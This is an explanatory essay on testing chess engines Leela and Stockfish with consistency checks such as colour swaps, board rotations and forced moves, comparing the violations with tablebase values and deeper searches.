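# Chess engines as a test of whether consistency checks reveal error

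## How a chess engine judges a position and what a consistency check adds

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a recommended move and a verdict, which is a number showing who stands better and by how much. Engines have consistently beaten the best human players for years. Two of the strongest, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), are free and open-source, so researchers can run them with any settings they like.

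That strength makes it hard to tell when a particular verdict is mistaken. The result of a game tests an engine as a whole, but a game involves dozens of verdicts, and the result does not show which were wrong. A grandmaster who disagrees with an engine about one position is probably wrong.

Even a beginner can sometimes see that a chess engine has made an error, without knowing which player stands better. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook on a1, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Swapping the colours and flipping the board from top to bottom gives Black a king on g8 and a rook on a8, leaves White with only a king on e1, and makes it Black's turn. Black now has the equivalent of every move White had, so the player to move must have the same prospects in both positions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried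 this kind of comparison on the engine Leela with much harder positions. They show one pair of positions related by mirroring and another related by rotation. Within these pairs, the winning chance that Leela gives the player to move changes by up to 69%.

### From a position to a number

An engine judges a position in two stages. In the first, evaluation, a function assigns the position a number without trying any moves. In both engines that function is now a neural network, which learned to make these estimates from a very large number of positions. The estimate is quick but rough, and it can easily miss that a queen will be lost in two moves. The second stage, search, is meant to catch such oversights. The engine plays out moves and replies in memory, evaluates the resulting positions, and uses those numbers to score the original position.

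Each position the engine examines while searching is a node. Depth is the number of half-moves it looks ahead, where a half-move is one move by one player. A user can cap either the nodes or the depth, and that cap is the engine's search budget. A verdict depends on the engine, the network and the budget, so Leela's verdict on a position can change with a different network or budget.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that a position and its mirror image get the same number. A network's training examples may include one kind of position more often than its mirror image, and a search may try the mirrored moves in a different order and reach its limit at a different point. Unless the programmers build the symmetry in, the two numbers will match only approximately.

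Stockfish combines a very large search with a small, fast network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine adjusts the previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish's announcement of version 14 describes the network as the part that provides the evaluation for positions. The search belongs to the alpha-beta family, which assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for that player and skips whatever cannot affect the choice. For example, if White's first candidate move leads to a slight advantage against the best reply, and the engine then finds a reply to the second candidate that wins White's queen, it can skip Black's other replies to the second candidate. Black will do at least that well, so White will prefer the first move. Stockfish uses a refinement called principal variation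 search, which treats the first move it examines as the best and searches the others only enough to confirm that they are worse. If one of them turns out not to be worse, the engine searches it again fully. The engine's verdict is the evaluation at the end of the line of play it considers best for both sides, so misjudging that one position can change the verdict.

Unlike Stockfish, Leela combines a large, slow network with a small search. The network gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search, and estimates how the game will end. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that a Leela network with 109 million parameters, playing from its move probabilities alone and without search, earned a rating above 2600 on Lichess. To search, Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions step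 by step. Each step starts from the position being judged and follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network favours and the search has hardly tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the engine averages the result into its record for every position along the path. Over many steps, the search concentrates on the strongest moves, and the evaluation of the position becomes that of the best move. Because the search averages its results, a strong reply found late tends to lower the evaluation gradually, whereas in Stockfish it could do so at once.

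Node counts therefore mean different things in the two engines. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 400 nodes per position by default. They played matches of at least 1,000 games between the engines to find the budget at which Stockfish was equally strong, which was about 81,000 nodes. With Stockfish's older evaluation function, written by human experts, the equivalent budget was about 4.1 million nodes.

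### Centipawns and expected scores

Stockfish traditionally scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +200 means an advantage worth about two pawns. This scale suits players but is a poor measure of how much two evaluations disagree. Scores of −200 and +200 are 400 centipawns apart, and so are +200 and +600. But as Fluri and colleagues point out, the first pair differs on who is winning, while both scores in the second pair indicate a likely win.

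An expected score avoids the problem. It runs from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win, from the point of view of the player to move. Leela produces this number directly. It is usually written q, and it comes with a second output, d, for the probability of a draw. Together they give the probability of a win. The expected score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

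q = p(win) − p(loss)

The three possible results also have to add up to certainty:

p(win) + d + p(loss) = 1

Adding the two equations removes p(loss) and leaves 2·p(win) + d = q + 1, so that

p(win) = (q + 1 − d) / 2

Suppose Leela returns q = 0.30 and d = 0.50. The winning chance is (0.30 + 1 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.40, which leaves a 0.10 chance of losing. With the same q and a d of 0.70, the winning chance would be 0.30 and the chance of losing would be zero. The same expected score can therefore describe a position with a risk of losing and one without. The size of a change also depends on which quantity a tester compares. If the winning chance falls by 69 percentage points, the expected score drops by 0.69 if all of that turns into draws and by 1.38 if it all turns into losses.

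Fluri and colleagues put Stockfish's scores on the same scale as Leela's by using Stockfish's own conversion from centipawns to chances of a win, draw and loss. The scores are still not quite comparable. Leela gives −1 or 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish gives them as soon as a loss or win is likely enough. This stretches the differences between Stockfish's scores, so a gap of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for both engines.

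### What a broken rule proves

A consistency check combines a relation P among the inputs, which a person can verify, with a relation Q that must then hold among the right answers. For the mirrored boards, P is that the second position is the mirror image of the first, and Q is that the two values are equal. Q can also be an inequality. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

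In their notation, f is the system under test and x₁, x₂ and so on are its inputs. The system is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If two inputs satisfy P, the right answers for them satisfy Q. So if the engine's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong. The violation does not show which answer is wrong or what the right value is. If Leela gives 0.6 to a position and 0.1 to its mirror image, the right value might be 0.6, 0.1, somewhere in between, or −1.

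A consistency check depends on its rule being true. Rotating the board 90 degrees preserves a position's value only if there are no pawns, since pawns move in one direction, and castling is not possible. A tester who forgets this will mistake legitimate differences for errors. Tiny differences are common and few people care about them, so testers usually count a violation only when the difference exceeds a stated threshold.

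People who use chess engines read a verdict of 0.6 as an estimate of how games from that position tend to go between strong players, and on that reading 0.6 can be exactly right. If the verdict is instead read as the result of perfect play by both sides, 0.6 must be wrong, because every position is then a win, a draw or a loss, and the only right values are 1, 0 and −1. The mirror rule holds on both readings, provided in the first case that the players are equally good with either colour. So on either reading, 0.6 and 0.1 cannot both be right.

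### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers face the same problem with ordinary programs. They call a source of correct outputs an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. For example, someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.3 to fifteen decimal places, but does know that the sine of x equals the sine of π − x. Running the program on both inputs and comparing the outputs can expose a fault even if the tester knows neither correct answer. This technique is called metamorphic testing. Fluri and colleagues present their own checks as an instance of it and cite a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

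*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) applied the method to Stockfish 15. It poses the oracle problem described above, which is how a tester can claim that an evaluation is wrong if the engine plays better than any potential tester. Its tool generates the transformed positions automatically, and tests on more than 40,000 positions produced deviations under every rule tried.

Metamorphic testing was originally used to find programming bugs, and chess engines have them. The list of changes in Leela Chess Zero's *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1* includes fixes for two bugs involving en passant, a special pawn capture, and a change to how the draw probability is calculated on some hardware. But even a bug-free engine can evaluate mirrored positions differently, because its network learned something lopsided or its search stopped too early. The check detects the disagreement in all these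 cases but doesn't identify the cause.

Chess is an unusually good setting for finding out how much consistency checks reveal. The engines play better than people, so the oracle problem is real. The rules are exact, and whether one position mirrors another is a matter of fact, whereas people can disagree about whether two questions are paraphrases. Repeating the checks takes little computation. Fluri and colleagues ran three of their four rules on 400,000 positions each, and all their work with Leela took the equivalent of 73.5 days on a single graphics processor. They could also make the engines almost perfectly deterministic, so a gap between two verdicts comes from the positions rather than chance. Most important, the right answer often becomes available later, from tables that list the exact result of every position with few pieces, from a much longer search, or from the results of games.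 A forecaster's contradictions are also easy to collect, but it may take years to find out whether its forecasts were wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29. The current versions are Stockfish 19, officially released on 5 September 2026 according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), and Leela 0.32.1, from November 2025. Positions where the older versions failed may not cause failures in the current ones. The two engines are also less independent than their search methods suggest. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of its network's training positions, which number in the hundreds of billions. When the engines agree about a position, the agreement may partly reflect what Stockfish learned from Leela's scores.

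### Proving an error and tracking error

If a consistency rule is true, a violation proves some error as a matter of logic, without any experiment. A much stronger claim, easily confused with this one, is that the amount of inconsistency tracks the amount of error. If so, the engine would be furthest from the truth in positions with large gaps, or an engine that contradicts itself more often would be wrong more often. This would make consistency checks much more useful, because someone without an answer key could use them to decide which verdicts to distrust and which of two systems to prefer.

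The modest claim does not imply the bigger one. An engine that returns 0 for every position never breaks the mirror rule, but it is wrong about every position that one side is winning. Suppose a second engine's verdicts are each off by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction. If all errors in that range are equally likely, about one mirrored pair in four will show a gap above 0.05. Ranking the engines by consistency alone would therefore put the useless first engine above the second.

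Real engines resemble neither of these, and their gaps and errors may well rise together. Whether they do has to be measured, and the early evidence is mixed. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela became more consistent when it searched more nodes, which also makes it stronger. But when they compared engines of different designs, they concluded that consistency does not necessarily correlate with standard measures of performance.

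## Choosing the rules and measuring how often engines break them

A tester needs to choose rules that can reveal gaps before checking whether those gaps correlate with errors. Several rules are available, and nearly all have exceptions.

### Turning a position into an equivalent one

Fluri and colleagues call the colour swap position mirroring. It is the same change already applied to the king on g1 and the rook on a1. It works for any position because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, and flipping the board exchanges those directions along with the pieces. Castling and en passant rights must be swapped too, so if White could still castle kingside before the swap, Black must be able to afterwards. The expected score stays the same, but a tester who reads scores from White's point of view, as many chess programs display them, has to reverse the sign.

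Left-right reflection swaps the a-file with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file and so on, without changing the colours of the pieces. It doesn't affect how pawns move, since they advance straight ahead and capture equally to both sides, but it does interfere with castling. A king that starts on the e-file ends up on the d-file, where the rules of chess don't allow castling. The reflection rule therefore holds once neither player has the right to castle, which covers most positions late in a game. Fluri and colleagues used reflection only on boards without pawns, although it would have worked on many of their ordinary positions.

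Kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move by the same rules whichever way the board is turned. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, a tester can rotate the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or flip it over either axis or either diagonal, and the player to move should have the same prospects in all eight positions, including the original. With even one pawn on the board, the eight positions are no longer equivalent, because pawns only move forward. A white pawn on e7 is one step from becoming a queen, but after a half-turn it stands on d2 with most of the board still to cross.

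A position also includes information that the diagram doesn't show. A player can claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position has occurred three times. A won position can therefore be a draw if 98 half-moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, so the tester has to copy that count along with the pieces. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the input to Leela's network includes the current position, the seven before it, and a mark on each that is a repetition. Identical diagrams with different histories are different inputs to the network, even when the history doesn't affect the game. The tester can easily avoid this by supplying both positions without a history and with the same count.

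### Following the game by one move

Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for instance when the king is in check and has a single square to go to. The player has nothing to decide, so making the move can't change anyone's prospects. It does change whose turn it is, and with it the sign of the expected score. If v(x) is the verdict before the forced move and v(x′) the verdict after it, the rule is

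v(x) = −v(x′)

and the gap is |v(x) + v(x′)|. An engine that gives 0.30 before the move should give −0.30 after it. If it gives −0.10, the gap is 0.20.

Pawns and castling rights don't matter for this rule, though the tester must let the move counter advance instead of copying it. A position and its mirror image are equally hard to search, but after a forced move the engine starts one half-move further along. With the same number of nodes, it can then reach positions that were just out of range before, so a large gap between the two evaluations may mean only that the first search stopped slightly too soon.

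The recommended-move rule works the same way, except that it uses the move the engine considers best. With perfect play, a best move preserves the value of the position, so the two verdicts should again be opposites. But no person can verify that the move is best. Suppose an engine correctly judges that White is winning, recommends a move that throws the win away, and then correctly judges the new position a draw. The engine has broken the rule even though both verdicts are right, because its mistake was in the move it recommended.

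This defense mostly fails for Leela, because its score for a position is its score for the best move it has found there. If it scores a position at 0.5 and recommends a rook move, then 0.5 is also its score for that move, so a very different score for the position after the move directly contradicts the first.

Some inconsistency is legitimate, however, if a verdict means the average result between strong but fallible players. The score before a move includes the chance that the player will go wrong on that move, so it should rise a little once the player has found the best move. Fluri and colleagues put this drift at the order of 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left in the game, because the score has to end at 1, 0 or −1. A player with a score of 0.6 who wins 40 half-moves later has gained 0.4, an average of 0.01 per half-move. If the win comes after 8 half-moves, the average is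 0.05. The drift is too small to matter in the middle of a game, but near the end it can look like a violation. Forced moves don't cause this drift, because a player with one legal move can't choose a bad one.

### Replacing a piece by a better one

The last rule is an inequality. If a tester replaces White's rook with a queen, White's prospects should not get worse, since a queen can make every move a rook can and more. This is nearly always true. In one exception, White has a king on c2 and a rook on c8, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4, and it is Black's move. White wins. With a queen on c8 instead, Black moves the rook to c4, giving check. White must take the rook or lose the queen, but taking it draws by stalemate, because Black is not in check and has no legal move. This exception is the basis of the Saavedra position, a famous study in which White has to promote a pawn to a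 rook because a queen would only draw.

Other replacements are riskier. A queen can't jump like a knight, so replacing a knight with a queen may remove a winning fork, and neither a bishop nor a knight is always stronger than the other. The new piece may also make the position illegal. If White is to move and White's new queen attacks Black's king, Black must have left the king in check on the previous turn.

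When an engine breaks this rule, someone still has to look at the position before calling it an error. The rule is also easy to satisfy, because an engine passes if it gives the same score with a rook as with a queen. Fluri and colleagues kept mainly to rules that always hold. In software testing terms, they preferred soundness (every reported bug is real) to completeness (the test catches as many bugs as possible). They suggest that as models improve and bugs become rarer, testers may have to use looser rules and have people check the violations.

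### Scales and thresholds

Every rule produces gaps of all sizes, and which of them look large depends on the scale. Centipawns exaggerate the differences between winning scores, and Leela's own conversion formula shows by how much. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) gives it as

cp = 90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q)

where q is the expected score. Solving for q turns +200 centipawns into 0.73, +600 into 0.91 and −200 into −0.73. The first two are 0.18 apart, while +200 and −200 are 1.47 apart, about eight times as much.

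Under this formula, a rise in expected score from 0 to 0.05 adds 7 centipawns, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 500. A tester who collects every gap above a fixed threshold of 50 centipawns will therefore collect many positions that one side is winning easily, where the exact size of the advantage hardly affects which move to play.

A tester could instead keep centipawns and use a relative threshold, counting a violation only when two evaluations differ by more than, say, 10%. This works in winning positions, where 600 and 650 centipawns differ by only about 8%. It works badly near zero, where 2 and 6 centipawns differ by a factor of three although no player could notice the difference, and the percentage may be undefined if one evaluation is exactly zero. Fluri and colleagues avoided both problems by using an absolute threshold on the expected score.

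A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to turning one draw in twenty games into a win, and a gap of 1 is the difference between drawing every game and winning every game. How large a gap must be to matter depends on what someone would do differently because of it. Fluri and colleagues report results for six thresholds, from 0.05 to 1.0, so readers can pick their own.

### Settings and positions

An engine running on several processor threads can score the same position differently on two runs, because the order in which the threads finish varies. These differences would look like violations of every rule. Fluri and colleagues ran Leela on one thread, had the network evaluate one position at a time, and switched off a feature that ends a search early once no other move can overtake the leading one. These changes slowed the engine without weakening it. The graphics processor still introduced a little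 randomness, which they judged negligible. Testers who can't control an engine this closely can score the same position several times to measure how much the score varies. They should also clear the engine's memory between searches, because otherwise the second search can reuse results from the first, making the difference between the two scores too small.

For the rules on colour swaps, forced moves and recommended moves, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. They wanted middlegames, because people have studied openings heavily and partly solved endgames. Each position had to come after move 15 and have at least 10 pieces, at least 6 of them other than pawns and kings. Positions without a queen needed at least 7 such pieces.

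Positions with many pieces and no pawns are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random to test rotations and reflections. Each has eight pieces, the same four for both players. These boards make a clean test, but they resemble almost nothing in the games Leela's network trained on. A high violation rate on them is therefore weak evidence of how often Leela contradicts itself in positions that people reach in play.

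### How often Leela broke the rules

With 400 nodes per position, Leela's gaps exceeded the six thresholds in these shares of cases:

| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection, no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
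| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

How often Leela's scores count as inconsistent depends heavily on the threshold in this table. For recommended moves, the rate is one position in five at the lowest threshold and about one in 3,000 at 0.5. Most of the small gaps are of little interest, and for recommended moves some may be legitimate drift. Large gaps are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions still leaves about 120 to study in which playing Leela's recommended move changed the score by more than 0.5.

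The rows are hard to compare with each other. The pawnless boards are unusual, and Fluri and colleagues also applied seven random symmetries to each of them and recorded only the largest difference, while the other rules got one comparison per position. If the seven comparisons were independent, a chance of about 3% each would be enough to produce a gap above 0.05 on 20% of boards. Comparisons of the same board are surely not independent, so the rate for a single symmetry is probably higher than 3%, but it must be below 20%.

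In the most instructive case, from a master game, Leela is playing Black and recommends moving a rook to e8. It puts Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move and 0% after it, because the move lets White force checkmate. The expected score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Before the move, Black's chance of losing is at most 32%, so the score is at least 0.36. Afterward it is at most 0. The gap is therefore at least that large, and probably much larger, because Black is now in danger of being mated.

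Drift can't explain a change like that, and the engine can't have been right both times, because the 68% was already an estimate of what would follow Re8. There is good reason to believe the second number, since the first search divided its 400 nodes among all of Black's moves, while the second used all 400 on the position after Re8. Someone who played the move Leela recommended at 400 nodes would have made a serious blunder, whereas a gap between two mirrored boards may leave the recommended move unchanged.

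### Rules that a network can't break

At the lowest threshold, Leela breaks the colour-swap rule about one-fiftieth as often as the rotation rule. This is mostly because its programmers designed it to treat White and Black as interchangeable, rather than because it learned to do so.

Leela Chess Zero's official documentation describes the network's input as 112 planes, each an 8 by 8 grid with one number per square. For each player, one plane marks the squares that hold pawns, another those that hold knights, and so on. The documentation doesn't specify from which side the planes show the board, but other sources do. When Balaz (2020), in *Input planes for neural network*, asked on Leela's forum whether the board turns with the player to move, another member answered that the networks always train from White's perspective and that things switch when Black is to move. In lczerolens, a software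 package for studying Leela's networks, the code flips the board from top to bottom when Black is to move and puts Black's pieces in the planes that would otherwise hold White's.

The colour swap therefore has almost no effect on what reaches the network. In the example with the king and rook, the program flips the swapped board back, so the network again receives a king on g1 and a rook on a1, both belonging to the player to move.

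One input to Leela's network still depends on colour. *UniMaia* (2026), which builds a model of human play on top of Leela's networks, lists a plane that indicates whether it is Black's turn. The code in lczerolens fills this plane with ones for Black and zeros for White. Leela's network could in principle treat the colours differently, so its symmetry is nearly but not exactly built in. The difference seems to matter little, because when Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained newer Leela networks with the same plane in *Chessformer*, their early experiments did not show that it and the other additional inputs changed performance.

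The search also preserves most of the symmetry. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page describes the engine's internal board as "color agnostic", meaning it stores own pieces and opponent pieces instead of white and black ones. If the network returns nearly the same numbers for both positions, the two searches should follow nearly the same path. The 0.4% mainly measures how far that one plane and the little remaining randomness can make the searches diverge.

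*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that flips the board for Black and has no input for absolute colour, which makes the symmetry between colours exact. Given equivalent histories, a position and its colour-swapped version become the same list of numbers, so the network has to return the same evaluation for both. A tester could run the colour swap on a million positions and find no violation, even if the network had never been trained. If the network overrates a certain attack for White, it overrates the same attack for Black by the same amount, so the colour swap would not reveal the error.

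An engine can treat the two colours differently even if its network treats them the same. Stockfish's network also encodes the board from each player's own side, and cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that the network's score is for the player about to move. Yet Fluri and colleagues found that swapping the colours changed Stockfish's score by more than 0.05 in 25% of positions, although its scores exaggerate differences. The search is a likely cause because it may skip different moves after the swap.

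Left-right reflection and rotation are more demanding checks for Leela, because its usual input doesn't remove those differences. Version 0.25 added support for an input format that Leela Chess Zero describes as allowing board flips and rotations. According to release notes quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, such a format is meant to stop trivially equivalent positions from producing different inputs. The 20% rate on pawnless boards suggests that the network Fluri and colleagues tested didn't use it. A network that did would pass many more checks because of its input format, which wouldn't show that its evaluations were any closer to the truth. Testers therefore need to know whether an engine could have failed a check before they count a pass in its favour.

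### Searching for violations on purpose

Random sampling is a slow way to find large gaps when they are as rare as in the table. Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution, which needs only the engine's evaluations and no access to the network's internals. They applied it to only one rule, the 180-degree rotation of a board without pawns, and let Leela search 1,600 nodes per position.

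The algorithm starts from 1,000 random boards and measures the gap between each board and its half-turn. It then compares boards in small groups, selects those with the largest gaps, and swaps pieces between pairs of the selected boards. For example, if both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the knights and bishops can trade places, so that the two players on each board still have the same material as each other. The algorithm also makes one random change to each new board, such as moving a piece, turning the board, making a legal move without a capture, or changing whose turn it is. After at most 20 generations it starts again with new random boards, and it stops once it has examined 50,000 positions, the same number as the random search it was compared with.

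| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

Random sampling's rate of 0.05% means about 25 boards in 50,000 have a gap above 0.5, and the genetic runs found roughly 100 to 250. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many failures with the genetic search, and by these rounded figures the second run did even better. But the advantage is confined to large gaps. At a threshold of 0.1 the two methods find similar numbers of violations, and at 0.05 the genetic search finds far fewer than random sampling.

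Those boards are probably less varied than their number suggests. A full round of 20 generations with 1,000 boards each uses about 20,000 positions, so unless many rounds ended early, most of the 50,000 descend from a few starting populations. Many of the violations may therefore be versions of the same weakness. The boards are useful for finding and repairing weaknesses, but not for estimating how often the engine goes wrong, because the algorithm selects boards on which the engine is inconsistent. The random sample is the right one for estimating a base rate or testing whether gaps and errors go together in ordinary use.

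### Was the engine strong enough?

Fluri and colleagues presented the violations they found as mistakes by a superhuman engine. In an online discussion, a chess player objected that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so few nodes, even at the 1,600 used in some experiments. With a single node, the player said, Leela was only about as strong as a human expert. When the player ran one of the published mirrored examples at home, Leela found the winning rook move in both versions within about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The player asked why the researchers had spent days of computing time on hundreds of thousands of positions but not even seconds on each of the examples.

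The authors replied with estimates of Leela's strength. A 2021 comparison put its human rating at roughly 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, and no human player has ever reached 2900. Contributors to Leela had told them that newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. After a private exchange, the player partly withdrew the objection and agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with between hundreds and 1,600 nodes, though probably not with a single node.

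The complaint about strength fails, but the point about 12,000 nodes still holds. Monroe and colleagues measured an older Leela network at about 20,000 search steps per second on powerful graphics processors. At that speed, 400 nodes take about 0.02 seconds and 12,000 take about 0.6 seconds. Anyone who analyses a game with such equipment will pass the tested budget almost at once, and at least some of the contradictions will disappear before the person has read the first verdict. The verdicts at 400 nodes were still wrong, even if a longer search corrects them. But the violation rate depends on the search budget, so rates at 400 nodes shouldn't be quoted as if they described Leela at full strength.

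### Newer engines

The rates also date from 2023. Leela's developers have since switched to a transformer, a kind of network that here treats each square of the board as a separate unit. Monroe and colleagues played it against an older network of about the same size. In 2,000 games at the shortest time limit, the transformer won 846, lost 223 and drew the rest, an advantage of about 112 Elo points.

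No one seems to have published a rerun of the four checks on one of these networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reused rotations, reflections and colour swaps to test large language models that were asked to evaluate chess positions. It also reports that several Stockfish versions were much more consistent in later tests, which used deeper searches and positions from real games, than Stockfish had been in an earlier study. In the discussion with the chess player, the authors said they expected broadly similar results from other versions of Leela.

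That expectation would be easy to test, since Fluri and colleagues released their code and every chess position they analysed, along with its scores. The new networks still receive the board from the perspective of the player to move, so their rate of colour-swap violations should again be close to zero, however accurate their other evaluations are.

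## Finding the right verdict from tablebases, deeper search and game results

To measure how far an engine's verdicts are from the truth, a tester needs a separate estimate of the right value, called a reference verdict. It can come from a tablebase, a much longer search, or game results. These references can disagree even when each is sound, because "right" has two meanings in chess.

### Perfect play and realistic play

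One standard is the result of perfect play, which is always 1, 0 or −1. Game theorists call it the minimax value, because one player always picks the move with the highest value and the other the move with the lowest. The other standard is the average result of games between strong but imperfect players.

Suppose a position is a draw with perfect play, but Black must find several difficult moves to hold it, and the engine gives White 0.3. Measured against perfect play, the right value is 0, so the engine is off by 0.3. But suppose that when strong players reach this position, White wins 35% of the games, draws 60% and loses 5%. White's average result is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, so the engine's verdict is exactly right as a forecast of these games, and a verdict of 0 would be off by 0.3.

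An engine is well calibrated if, over all the positions it scores at 0.3, the results average 0.3. This is a weaker property than being right about each position. If half of those positions average 0.6 and the other half 0, the engine is well calibrated at 0.3 but wrong by 0.3 on every one of them.

Measuring error as distance from the perfect-play value also penalizes caution. A verdict of 0.7 in a won position has an error of 0.3, although the engine has picked the right winner. A tester could instead round each verdict to the nearest of −1 (loss), 0 (draw) and 1 (win), and count only wrong results as errors. A verdict of 0.7 would then be right in a won position and wrong in a drawn one, but the test would no longer distinguish a verdict of 0.45 from one of 0.

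A forecast also needs to specify the players. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, points out that Stockfish's conversion from centipawns to winning chances is based on games the engine played against itself, while the chess site Lichess bases its conversion on games by players rated around 2300. The same centipawn score can therefore forecast results well for one group of players and poorly for another.

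### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase gives the exact perfect-play value of every position with a particular set of pieces. No evaluation function is involved. The program that builds it starts from finished games and works backwards:

1. It lists every position with those pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
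3. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position marked as lost.
4. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until they mark nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures and promotions change the set of pieces on the board, so the program first needs the tables for the resulting sets. Lichess' *Op1* gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and one pawn, which requires 175 other eight-piece endings. Allowing promotion only to a queen would reduce that to 8, but some values would be wrong because a player occasionally has to promote to a lesser piece, as in the Saavedra position.

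The makers of a tablebase verify it with a consistency check. For example, if the table lists a position as won in three half-moves, some move must lead to a position listed as lost in two. Passing the check for every entry proves the table correct, because each listed win can then be followed move by move to checkmate, and from each listed draw both players can avoid losing. A consistency check on an engine proves much less, because it compares only a few verdicts with each other, and none of them has to be traced to a finished game.

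Programs and disks can still fail, so a second, separately built table is a useful check. In the forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* (2024), Bojun Guo, one of the makers of the free seven-piece tables, wrote that he had not yet seen an independently verified seven-piece result. Another participant replied that he couldn't recall anyone finding an error in the tables.

### What the tables cover

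Guo and Ronald de Man completed those tables in 2018, as Lichess announced in revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. They cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, except those with castling rights. About 420 trillion legal positions have exactly seven pieces.

There are about 38 quadrillion positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Marc Bourzutschky made tables for the positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, which leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. According to Lichess, these positions make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in practice. A game begins with eight such pairs, and often at least one survives. The tables take up 63 tebibytes.

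In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), de Man, who posts as syzygy, describes a program that can in principle build a complete eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. He has used it to make two tables, one for six knights against a lone king and one for four knights against two rooks. The statistics of the four-knight table match those Bourzutschky had calculated. De Man estimates that the full set of 2,520 tables would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doesn't expect anyone to build it soon, if ever.

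These tables don't give an exact value for any of the positions in which Fluri and colleagues looked for violations. The master-game positions have too many pieces, and the random eight-piece boards have no pawns, so the published tables don't cover them. Tables for the random boards could be computed, however. Both players have the same three pieces besides the king, so at most 20 tables would cover all 200,000 boards. De Man thinks 12.5 days is reasonable for each of the largest pawnless tables on his own computer. At that rate, one such machine would need about eight months to compute all 20.

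The tester must also decide how to treat the fifty-move rule. Some seven-piece wins require more than 500 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so they are draws under the rules of chess. The Syzygy tables can identify these cases because they record the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Bourzutschky's tables record the distance to checkmate, a winning capture or a promotion, which doesn't show whether the win comes within the fifty-move limit. An engine that scores such a position near 0 may be applying the rule correctly, so a comparison is fair only if the engine and the table use the same rule and the same move count.

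### Tablebases as a standard for moves

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used six-piece tablebases to study human mistakes. They considered using a strong engine as the judge but decided against it. An engine may score one move some centipawns higher than another even when both lead to the same result, and they saw no clear rule for when such a difference is an error. With a tablebase, a move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

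Anderson and colleagues took all positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games and a million tournament games. They excluded positions that were already lost for the player to move, since no move can make a lost position worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by masters. They found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or remaining time did. One simple measure of difficulty is how many of the legal moves are blunders.

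The researchers acknowledge a drawback of the strict definition. If two moves both keep a draw, the tablebase rates them as equal, even if one sets the opponent a much harder problem and would therefore be better for a player hoping to win. The researchers considered a softer definition of a blunder, based on how often opponents go wrong, but kept the strict one for their study.

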